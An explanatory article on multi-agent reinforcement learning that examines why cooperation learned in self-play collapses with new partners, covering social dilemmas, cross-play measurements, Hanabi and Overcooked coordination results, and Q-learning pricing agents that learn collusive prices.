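# How Learned Cooperation Fails When Co-Players Change

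## What does it mean for trained agents to cooperate?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent is a program that observes part of its surroundings, chooses actions and receives a numerical reward, which training aims to increase. Researchers have applied the method to board games, warehouse robots, driving and electronic trading. They also use it to study cooperation, because agents that train together in games with partly conflicting interests sometimes learn behaviour that benefits them all. This cooperation often depends on the specific partners they trained with. It can collapse when a partner defects, when a partner changes its behaviour partway through a game, or when an agent from another training run replaces a partner.

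*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes a simple training loop in which every agent picks an action at each time step. Together these actions change the state of the environment, and each agent then receives its own reward and a new observation. The loop repeats until the game ends, and one complete run is called an episode. The agents start by acting at random, and over many episodes the learning algorithm shifts them towards actions that bring a higher total reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its actions. The policy may be a table with four entries for a small game, but it is usually a neural network for a game on a grid or a screen.

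The usual formal model is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each player. In many versions a player sees only part of the state. Player $i$ tries to maximise the expected discounted return

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t^1, \ldots, a_t^N)\right]$$

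where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t^j$ is the action of player $j$, $r_i$ is player $i$'s reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent whose training uses nothing but its own reward from the game is a selfish learner.

Player $i$'s reward depends on the actions of all $N$ players. Any other agent whose actions affect that reward is a co-player, and a learner that does not model a co-player separately treats it as part of the environment. Because co-players are also learning, each player faces an environment whose behaviour keeps changing, as Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. This is called non-stationarity, and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods for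 coping with it. Non-stationarity matters for cooperation because a learned policy is a response to the particular co-players present during training. The best response to a fixed policy is whatever policy earns the most against it, and if the co-player switches to a different policy, the best response can change completely.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and ten times

In some games all players receive the same reward, and in others, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In mixed-motive games, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player is tempted to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it.

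The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of these payoffs, with the lone defector's highest, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and the lone cooperator's. It adds that many authors also require mutual cooperation to give each player at least as much as taking turns exploiting each other, which holds here because 3 is more than the average of 2.5.

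Repeating the game changes the problem because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. If both players know exactly how many rounds there will be, a well-known argument still leads to defection in every round. Nothing follows the last round, so both defect in it. Their choices in the round before therefore cannot affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. The argument needs strong assumptions about what each player knows of the other's rationality, and people in long games mostly do not defect consistently until the final few rounds. Without a known last round, the argument does not apply, and strategies that reward cooperation with cooperation can sustain it.

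The best known of them, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The table gives ten-round totals for tit-for-tat and two policies that ignore the partner's moves, with the row player's score first.

| Policy | With a copy of itself | With always-cooperate | With tit-for-tat | With always-defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-cooperate | 30 to 30 | 30 to 30 | 30 to 30 | 0 to 50 |
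| Tit-for-tat | 30 to 30 | 30 to 30 | 30 to 30 | 9 to 14 |
| Always-defect | 10 to 10 | 50 to 0 | 14 to 9 | 10 to 10 |

Suppose one training run ends with two always-cooperate policies and another ends with two tit-for-tat policies. In self-play, which pairs policies that trained together, both pairs score 30 to 30 and make exactly the same moves. Pairing an always-cooperate agent with a tit-for-tat agent doesn't distinguish them either. They behave differently only against a defector, where always-cooperate loses all ten rounds, while tit-for-tat loses the first and draws the other nine.

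Always-cooperate is indiscriminate cooperation because it cooperates whatever its partner does. Tit-for-tat is conditional cooperation because it cooperates with partners who cooperate and stops cooperating with those who don't. In a game of exactly ten rounds, the best response to always-cooperate is to defect every time, which earns 50 points. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which earns 32 points and leaves tit-for-tat with 27. A strategy's exploitability is roughly how much its partner gains by playing the best response instead of always cooperating, together with how much the strategy loses as a result.

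This blind spot exists because two policies can differ in situations that never arise when they play each other. Grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner first defects and then defects for good, also scores 30 with a copy of itself. Neither copy defects first, so their play never reveals the threat. The problem is worse in a trained network. Training gives it little reason to behave sensibly in situations it has not met, so its response to a defector may be arbitrary rather than part of a strategy.

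### Games with many small steps

Most of the games that researchers now use have no move labelled "cooperate", as the Prisoner's Dilemma does, only actions such as walking left or picking an apple. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperativeness as a property of policies. They call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma when it has a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting ones whose long-run payoffs satisfy the inequalities of a matrix-game dilemma. Because cooperativeness comes in degrees, researchers have to separate the two sets by choosing a threshold on some measure of behaviour. In an apple-gathering game where players could knock each other out with a beam, for example, Leibo and colleagues used the rate at which agents fired it.

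Three such games recur in the literature. In the Coin Game, two players, each assigned a colour, move around a small grid where coins of both colours appear. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Their combined score is highest when neither takes the other's coins.

Cleanup is a public goods problem. Apples grow in a field only if a separate aquifer is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the aquifer, so if nobody cleans it, no apples grow. But cleaning earns no direct reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent does better if someone else cleans.

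In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more unpicked apples remain nearby, and a patch that the players strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. An individual player gains by picking quickly, but the group needs its members to hold back.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, checked that Cleanup and Harvest (their version of the commons game) are social dilemmas. They changed the environment so that some agents could not clean, or could not pick apples where few were left, and then compared the payoffs of cooperators and defectors in groups with different mixes of the two. This tests the games, but does not show whether an agent that learns freely in one of them and leaves some apples on the trees is cooperating or is just slow.

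The Coin Game provides a close counterpart to the ten-round example. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained one pair of networks on the sum of both players' rewards, and these learned to cooperate. They trained another pair selfishly, and these learned to grab every coin. They then combined the two kinds of policy into a tit-for-tat agent, which follows the cooperative policy while estimating how much its partner has gained by not cooperating. Once that gain passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for a while. The pure cooperator averaged 68 points when paired with a copy of itself, and the tit-for-tat agent averaged 63. Against the selfish agent, the pure cooperator fell to −56 and the tit-for-tat agent to −14. Choosing between them on self-play scores would therefore favor the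 pure cooperator, which loses far more to a selfish partner.

Two details from the same experiments help explain why conditional cooperation is hard to learn. First, an agent that sees only the current board cannot reciprocate, because the board doesn't show who took whose coin, so the agent needs some form of memory. Second, Lerer and Peysakhovich warned that when they trained a network to estimate the value of each move, its estimates for taking the partner's coins could be inaccurate, because cooperative policies never take them. They got usable estimates only after adding selfish and random behaviour to the training data.

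### Three ways a co-player can change

The mildest change is to swap the partner for one from another training run: the same game, the same rewards and the same algorithm, with only the random numbers different. This pairing is called cross-play, and Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used it as a cheap stand-in for play with human strangers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the current definition for two-player games with a shared reward. Call the two runs $A$ and $B$, and let $J(A_1, B_2)$ be the expected return when run $A$ supplies the policy for the first seat and run $B$ the policy for the second. The cross-play score is the mean over the two ways of seating them:

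$$\text{cross-play}(A,B)=\frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{2}$$

The self-play score is $J(A_1,A_2)$, the return of a pair that trained together. The gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score, each taken over many runs. A large gap is a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions. A convention, such as driving on the left, is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the partner follows the same one.

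In a mixed-motive game, an average like this can hide how unequally the players score. When always-cooperate meets always-defect over ten rounds, the mean score per player is 25, compared with 30 when always-cooperate plays itself. But the cooperator scores 0 and the defector scores 50, so the two scores need to be reported separately.

Conventions can also look like cooperation. Imagine a pair of agents that has learned to defect in round one as a signal. Each then cooperates for the remaining nine rounds if its partner also opened with a defection, and otherwise defects throughout. With a copy of itself, this policy scores 28, nearly the score for cooperating in every round. With tit-for-tat, which is willing to cooperate, it ends at 14 to 9. Always-defect gives the right signal by defecting in round one, and beats it 46 to 1. Cooperating only with partners that follow the convention learned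 in training is called conventional cooperation. In self-play it is hard to distinguish from conditional and indiscriminate cooperation, so telling them apart requires partners chosen for that purpose.

Cooperation can also fail because partners have different aims, even when they predict each other correctly. A selfish learner paired with a prosocial agent, whose training objective gives positive weight to the rewards of others, may predict its partner perfectly and use those predictions to exploit it. A shared convention would not be enough to prevent this. The difference between unfamiliar partners and partners with different aims matters when interpreting results, because an unfamiliar partner may still have the same aims. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes partners trained by the same method from those trained by other methods,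 but all of them are trying to coordinate in that setting.

Finally, the same partner can change its behavior during play. If it cooperates for five rounds and then defects for five, always-cooperate scores 15 to the partner's 40, and tit-for-tat scores 19 to the partner's 24. The reverse order is more informative because it shows whether an agent will resume cooperating. When the partner defects for five rounds and then cooperates for five, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation and both score 21. Grim trigger keeps defecting and scores 29 to the partner's 9. A test against a partner that always defects would miss this difference, because grim trigger and tit-for-tat score the same against it.

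### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

The damage from any of these changes depends on whether the agent is still learning. Developers can freeze a policy when training ends or let it keep training with the new partner. A frozen policy may still react, as tit-for-tat does, but the rule behind its reactions stays fixed.

Freezing a policy leaves it open to exploitation by an opponent that has time to learn against it. When Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one Coin Game player as a pure cooperator and trained a new selfish agent against it, the agent learned to exploit the cooperator, which could not adjust.

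An agent that keeps learning can adjust when its partner changes, though not necessarily by cooperating more. Against a constant defector, cooperating earns 0 a round and defecting earns 1, so ordinary reward-driven updates make cooperation rarer, which protects the agent from exploitation. But if the partner later becomes an unconditional cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3, so the same updates still favor defection. The agent can return to cooperation only if its partner reciprocates and it learns that defecting now makes the partner less likely to cooperate later.

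Simple learners often fail to discover this. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained pairs of agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, starting every game as if both players had just cooperated. Each policy could see the previous round, and the available policies included tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Cooperation emerged reliably only when they changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better move even in a single round, which means the game was no longer a dilemma. The result shows where learning tends to end up when agents start from scratch and take no account of how their co-player is learning. It is weaker evidence about how quickly an established cooperator would stop cooperating.

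A snapshot of a learning population can mislead in the other direction too. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) followed selfish learners through training in the original version of the commons game. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful and harvests were good. Then the agents became efficient enough to deplete the apples, and their harvests fell to less than half of what they had collected when moving at random. A single agent playing alone had learned to harvest sustainably, so the collapse came from learning alongside others. Harvests recovered from about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above their early level, because the agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam that removes its target for 25 steps, which left fewer of them picking at any one time. A policy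 frozen early or late in that run would therefore have come from a population with good harvests, but the early agents were too unskilled to overharvest and the late ones preserved the apples by shooting each other.

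## Why do agents fail with partners from other training runs?

The simplest case is a game with ten identical levers, which Hu and colleagues used to introduce the problem. Two players each pull one lever without communicating. Both get 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Neither can gain by defecting, so they fail only when they don't coordinate.

Suppose two reinforcement learners start by pulling levers at random. If a learner's partner pulls lever $k$ with probability $q_k$, then pulling lever $k$ earns the learner $q_k$ on average, so every lever is worth 0.1 at first. By chance, the pair then matches on lever 7 slightly more often than on the others. Each learner becomes a little more likely to pull lever 7, which raises that lever's value to its partner, and this repeats until both pull it every time and score a perfect 1. A second run might use the same program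 with a different random seed, the number that determines the initial network weights and the random choices made in training. If that pair happens to match more often on lever 3 early on, it learns to pull lever 3 every time. A player from the first run and a player from the second then score 0 together, although the runs differ only in their random seeds.

Researchers call it symmetry breaking when learners settle on one of several options that are equivalent under the rules. The learners here must do this to score 1, and they get the same reward whichever lever they settle on.

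In longer games, a policy also becomes unreliable in situations that its partner never creates. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or rank. A pair can learn to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*. After that, neither agent sees many games in which "blue" only identifies blue cards, so training does little to prepare them for such games. Random exploration created many unusual situations early in training, but both partners were still beginners, and later updates to the same weights can overwrite what they learned. When a stranger hints "blue" just to identify a blue card, the agent plays its leftmost card by mistake, and the game moves into a position that neither player has practised.

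This failure is a form of overfitting, in which a learner fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Here the examples are co-players, and the agent may have trained with only one.

### Measuring the loss between runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a way to measure this overfitting. They ran the same two-player experiment $D$ times, changing only the seed, and collected the results in a joint policy correlation matrix with $D$ rows and $D$ columns. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the two players' combined return, averaged over 100 episodes, when player 1 comes from run $i$ and player 2 from run $j$. The diagonal therefore holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. If $\bar D$ is the mean of the diagonal and $\bar O$ the mean of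 everything else, the average proportional loss is

$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

Here is an invented matrix for three runs:

| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 from run A | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Player 1 from run B | 18 | 28 | 15 |
| Player 1 from run C | 21 | 18 | 32 |

The diagonal averages 30 and the other six cells average 18, so $R_- = (30-18)/30 = 0.4$, a loss of 40%. Scores vary a lot among those six cells. When player 1 from run A gets a partner from run C, the pair scores 24, but with a partner from run B it scores 12. Each cell is the sum of the two players' rewards, so it doesn't show any inequality between them.

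The main test was Laser Tag, a game in which a player who hits the other twice with a beam scores a point and sends them back to a starting position. The table shows results for independent learners, which treat the other player as part of the environment, and for a population-based method.

| Game and map | Independent: same run | Independent: different runs | Loss | Population: same run | Population: different runs | Loss |
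| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laser Tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser Tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13.1% |
| Laser Tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

(For small3, Lanctot and colleagues print losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which don't follow from their own averages. The table applies the formula.)

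The loss was 34.2% even on small2, where the players could see almost everything. It grew on larger maps where they saw less, likely because an agent that can't see its co-player has to rely more on what that co-player usually does. The combined score in Laser Tag is just the number of successful tags, so these losses show that skills fitted to one co-player transfer badly, not that agents become less generous to strangers.

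In the population-based method, each player builds up a set of policies, starting with one that moves at random. Each new policy learns an approximate best response to a mixture of the other player's policies, and every policy in the mixture has at least a minimum chance of being the opponent. The new policy therefore can't depend on one co-player's habits. With ten levels of policies, the loss on small2 fell to 5.5%. On small4, the loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five, and the last five levels added little. The method lowered self-play scores in most of the games. In Pathfind, for example, the score fell from 108.73 to 90.15.

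The failure hardly appears in Gathering and Pathfind. This version of Gathering has no tagging, and its apples come back at a fixed rate however many the players pick, so a good route between apples works alongside almost any partner. In Pathfind, both players get a point when both have reached their destinations, so they depend on each other, but each can head for its own destination. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that neither game required coordination. If that is right, a shared reward isn't enough to cause the failure. There must also be at least two good ways to play together, and one player's part in the first way must do badly with the other player's part in the second.

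We can learn little about social dilemmas from the Gathering result, though. Unlike in Commons Harvest, picking fast does no lasting damage in Gathering, so the agents had not learned any restraint that new partners could disrupt.

### Other-Play and Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tried to prevent arbitrary symmetry breaking during training. Their method, Other-Play, needs a list $\Phi$ of the game's symmetries, meaning relabellings of observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi these are the ways of swapping the five colours. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest return $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. Other-Play instead looks for

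$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

where $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. In practice, each player sees the colours shuffled in its own way in every training game. One player's blue may be the other's red, so a private meaning for "blue" stops working.

In a variant of the lever game, one of the ten levers pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1. Self-play learners avoid the 0.9 lever and pick one of the other nine, so learners from different runs match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can identify without a prior agreement, and they score 0.9 with partners from any run.

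Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods to play Hanabi, which has a maximum score of 25. The baseline was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the strongest reinforcement learning method for the game at the time. One variant added the auxiliary task of predicting whether the agent's own cards are playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
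| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical and don't predict the cross-play scores. In one mismatched SAD pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

The 12 agents used four network designs, so the drop to 2.52 is not purely an effect of the seed. Hu and colleagues also tested a published self-play agent, which they chose for its good cross-play. It scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 with agents that differed only in seed. Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with this agent and one with the researchers' best Other-Play agent. They averaged 9.15 with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the Other-Play agent. The self-play agent's score fell by only 3 points with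 other seeds but by almost 15 with people, so cross-play between seeds is a weak guide to how an agent will do with unfamiliar partners in general.

Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on the listed symmetries. For example, the worst-matched agent trained with SAD and Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that shuffling the colours doesn't change. The list can also be hard to obtain, since finding a game's symmetries is computationally difficult. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for a list by training a series of agents, each of which learns to respond to the level below. The Other-Play team had got poor cross-play from k-level reasoning, but Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and reached competitive results. *Expected Return Symmetries*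 (2025) instead learned the symmetries of Hanabi, including equivalences that go beyond relabelling.

### Overcooked with human partners

Shortly before Other-Play, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found a similar failure in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which they reported in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks have 400 time steps to deliver as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook, and then plate and deliver it for 20 points.

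Carroll and colleagues argue that self-play produced agents that beat experts at Go because the game is competitive, and that this success need not carry over to cooperation with people. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for the worst its opponent can do can only gain from the opponent's mistakes. When the reward is shared, an agent plans on its partner doing the right thing, so the partner's mistakes lower the reward for both.

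"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" used games between pairs of people in five kitchen layouts to train two imitation models, each on a separate half of the data. One model served as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for a new human. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the stand-in. The stand-in's clumsy play doesn't explain the whole drop, because an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored far higher with it.

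Sixty people recruited online then played with one agent each. The agent trained with the human model did better than both alternatives in three of the five layouts and about as well as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage was significant over self-play ($p = 0.01$) and over a small population of agents trained together ($p < 0.01$). That analysis left out 41 games, many of them with people who got in the agent's way or just watched it. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant ($p = 0.06$). The effect was also weaker than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits.

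In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one and waited for its soup while their human partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks walk around a loop, an agent usually relied on traffic moving in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

The population-trained agents had similar problems, although Lanctot and colleagues had used a population to fix them. The results probably differed because the populations worked differently. Carroll and colleagues used three agents and repeatedly replaced the worst with a modified copy of the best, which makes the agents likely to share a convention, whereas Lanctot and colleagues kept old policies as partners.

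Later work widened the range of training partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Only CoMeDi, an agent built to handle varied conventions, beat the average score people got with an expert human partner ($p = 0.045$). Of 5,000 observations from CoMeDi's games, only 2,349 matched one convention with more than 50% probability, so people's play often didn't clearly fit a single convention.

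### How far has the gap closed?

Agents given plain training still fail with partners from other runs. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained independent learners in Overcooked, with ten seeds per layout. They averaged 287 points in self-play and 41 in cross-play in Coordination Ring, 158 and 32 in Counter Circuit, and 253 and 187 in Cramped Room. By Lanctot's formula, the losses are 86%, 80% and 26%. The loss is largest in Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to agree on a direction. The paper's own method had the best cross-play score in every layout, with a small gap between self-play and cross-play. In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the problem to kitchens with up to five cooks, and their agents also did better than self-play agents when joining unfamiliar collaborators.

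Many algorithms include an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping action choices random. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) made this bonus far larger than usual and achieved the best cross-play score between seeds in Hanabi as of late 2025. In the lever game, a large bonus would keep lever 7's early lead from compounding. The paper proves that, for policies stored as tables, a large enough bonus makes every run converge to the same joint policy. The extra randomness lowers self-play scores, but agents can often make up for this by always taking their most likely action after training.

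However, a small gap doesn't guarantee a good score. With ten identical levers, a policy that respects the symmetry has to pick one at random. It scores only 0.1 with either its training partner or a stranger, so the gap is zero. The entropy paper also gives examples of games where its method can't find the best symmetric policy.

Tests between seeds might also overstate how well a method works with new partners if separate teams would write different code for it. Wolski and colleagues checked this for Other-Play in Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark. They trained 176 policies from 22 versions of the code and discarded 11 versions with weak self-play. The remaining policies scored an average of 4.89 with other seeds of the same version and 4.85 across versions, which is no meaningful difference. This supports using the simpler test between seeds, but the result covers only one game and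 one method.

Language-model agents can fail in the same way without having trained together on a game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had them play one in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light at no loss of points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Without an agreed code, removing the wall is best and guarantees a net 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob in one recorded game, described the natural convention as "light on" for the dog. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall. Greater capability didn't reliably help, since the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

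A shared written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the agents in this game to choose the wall consistently. But it also made agents too cautious in games where they could have built a convention while playing.

In these benchmarks, agents trained with a well-chosen method now do almost as well with partners from other seeds of that method as with partners from their own run. The gap remains large for plain training, and success with other seeds doesn't guarantee success with people. In all these recent tests, the partners also share the same goal.

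### When the players prefer different conventions

That assumption can fail even in Overcooked. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied pool of self-play partners added onions anyway, and the mixed soups earned no reward. The pool included partners that made the highest-scoring soup in different ways, but none with other tastes.

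In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) built such differences into a game called Allelopathic Harvest. Twenty-four agents share a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. An agent gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and can replant unripe berries in a new colour. Berries ripen much faster when more of the field has the same colour, so everyone gains from agreeing on one, but groups prefer different colours. Replanting also takes time away from eating. Agents can use a beam to remove each other from play for 200 steps.

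With four equal groups, the agents competed over colours, used the beam more and earned little. When one group had 11 members and the others had 5, 4 and 4, the field gradually turned red, the largest group's colour. Members of two other groups eventually learned to plant red, although they preferred other colours. Even when all the agents had the same favourite colour, they stopped replanting once it covered about 58% of the field, because each did better by eating and leaving the replanting to others. With equal groups, making one colour brighter on screen was enough to decide which colour won, so the outcome could depend on a detail unrelated to the rewards.

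Köster and colleagues trained 12 networks and drew the 24 players from them at random in each episode, so that the majority's favourite colour varied. They didn't swap agents between separate runs, and this was the closest they came. The agents could have learned to look for the majority and follow it, but instead they continued to adjust only slowly over many episodes.

If an agent from a red field joined a yellow one, it could replant yellow berries as red. That helped its old population, but it would slow everyone's harvest in the new one. An agent that preferred red and didn't care about the others would do the same.

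Two agents that are both willing to share can still fail to cooperate if they learned different conventions for taking turns. Suppose two players choose each round whether to claim a prize or yield it. If only one claims, that player gets 3 points and the other gets 1. If both claim or both yield, they get nothing. In each of two training runs, a pair learns to take turns, so each player averages 2 points per round. In run A, player 1 claims in odd rounds and player 2 in even rounds. In run B, the order is reversed. If player 1 from run A plays with player 2 from run B, both claim in odd rounds and yield in even ones, so neither ever scores.

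Suppose that both runs also taught their agents to deter greed by claiming in every later round if the partner claims out of turn. Both agents claim in round one, so each treats the other as greedy. From round two onwards, each faces a partner that claims every time, as a real defector would. Each agent looked like a conditional cooperator in its own run, but its cooperation depended on the partner sharing its convention for taking turns. It may never have met a partner with a different convention in training, because the partners that claimed out of turn there were exploring at random or had not yet learned to share.

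Agents that have different preferences or were trained separately don't always fail to cooperate. Separately trained agents have cooperated in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, but agents trained on different ideas of fairness have failed to. The same question arises about whether pricing agents can cooperate with new rivals.

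## Does price collusion learned in training survive new rivals?

Two sellers of similar products earn more if both keep their prices high, but each can win customers by undercutting the other. This is a social dilemma for the sellers, and cooperating means charging a high price. Economists call this collusion, and buyers pay more because of it. Pricing agents therefore offer a test of learned cooperation in which customers benefit if the cooperation breaks down with a new rival.

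The question matters for competition law, which mostly targets explicit agreements between firms. If agents learned to keep prices high by trial and error, without communicating, there would be no such agreement.

### The pricing game

Most of this research builds on a game that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms set prices at the same time, round after round, and each pays 1 to make a unit of its product. If firm $i$ charges $p_i$, the share of buyers who choose its product is

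$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

and its profit is $(p_i-1)\,q_i$. The 1 at the end of the denominator stands for buyers who choose neither product. In a single round, the equilibrium is for both firms to charge about 1.47, because neither can then gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. With only these two prices, the formula gives a Prisoner's Dilemma:

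| Firm's own profit | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.92 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Firm charges 1.92 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

When both firms move to the higher price, the share of buyers who go without rises from about 6% to 27%.

The collusion index measures how much of the possible gain the firms achieve:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ is the profit in the one-shot equilibrium, and $\pi^M$ is the profit at monopoly prices. The index is 0 for competitive pricing, 1 (or 100%) for full collusion, and negative if the firms earn less than they would by competing. At an index of 85%, each firm earns a profit of about 0.32.

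The agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of how much profit will follow, now and later, from charging price $a$ in situation $s$. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so the agents have a memory of one round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. After each round, the agent updates only the entry it has just used:

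$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the profit from that round, $s'$ the new situation, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\delta$ the weight on future profit, set at 0.95. The agent picks prices at random at first, and then more and more often picks the price with the highest estimate. One round of memory is enough to react to a price cut, so the agents could in principle learn something like tit-for-tat.

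### High prices and punishment

Calvano and colleagues let 1,000 pairs of agents play until neither agent's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. The index averaged 85% in their main setting and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

Economists call high prices collusive only if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them by making undercutting unprofitable. To test for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a single round, then let both agents follow their learned policies. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven rounds. Where both agents had settled on 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. The agent that cut its price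 first typically lost 3–4% of its discounted profits, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The agents never learned grim trigger, which punishes any cut permanently, because random exploration would eventually have set it off and trapped both at low prices.

The agents also priced nearly competitively when punishment could not work. When they had no memory, the index was only slightly above what the coarse grid of prices alone would produce. When $\delta$ was 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the index was 16%. All of this looks like conditional cooperation, but each agent had faced only the partner it trained with.

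### A rival from another run

Training in this game can take 2 million rounds, which is 57 years if prices change every 15 minutes. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) therefore treats learning in a live market as impractical. A firm would have to train its agent beforehand against a simulated rival, so in a real market the agent would face rivals it had not trained with.

Calvano and colleagues tried a version of this by rematching their trained agents, which could still update their tables but no longer explored at random. The index dropped from 85% to about 20%, and they concluded that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific". The index then rose quickly, and the new pairs settled at a somewhat lower level of collusion than the original pairs, in less than a tenth of the original training time.

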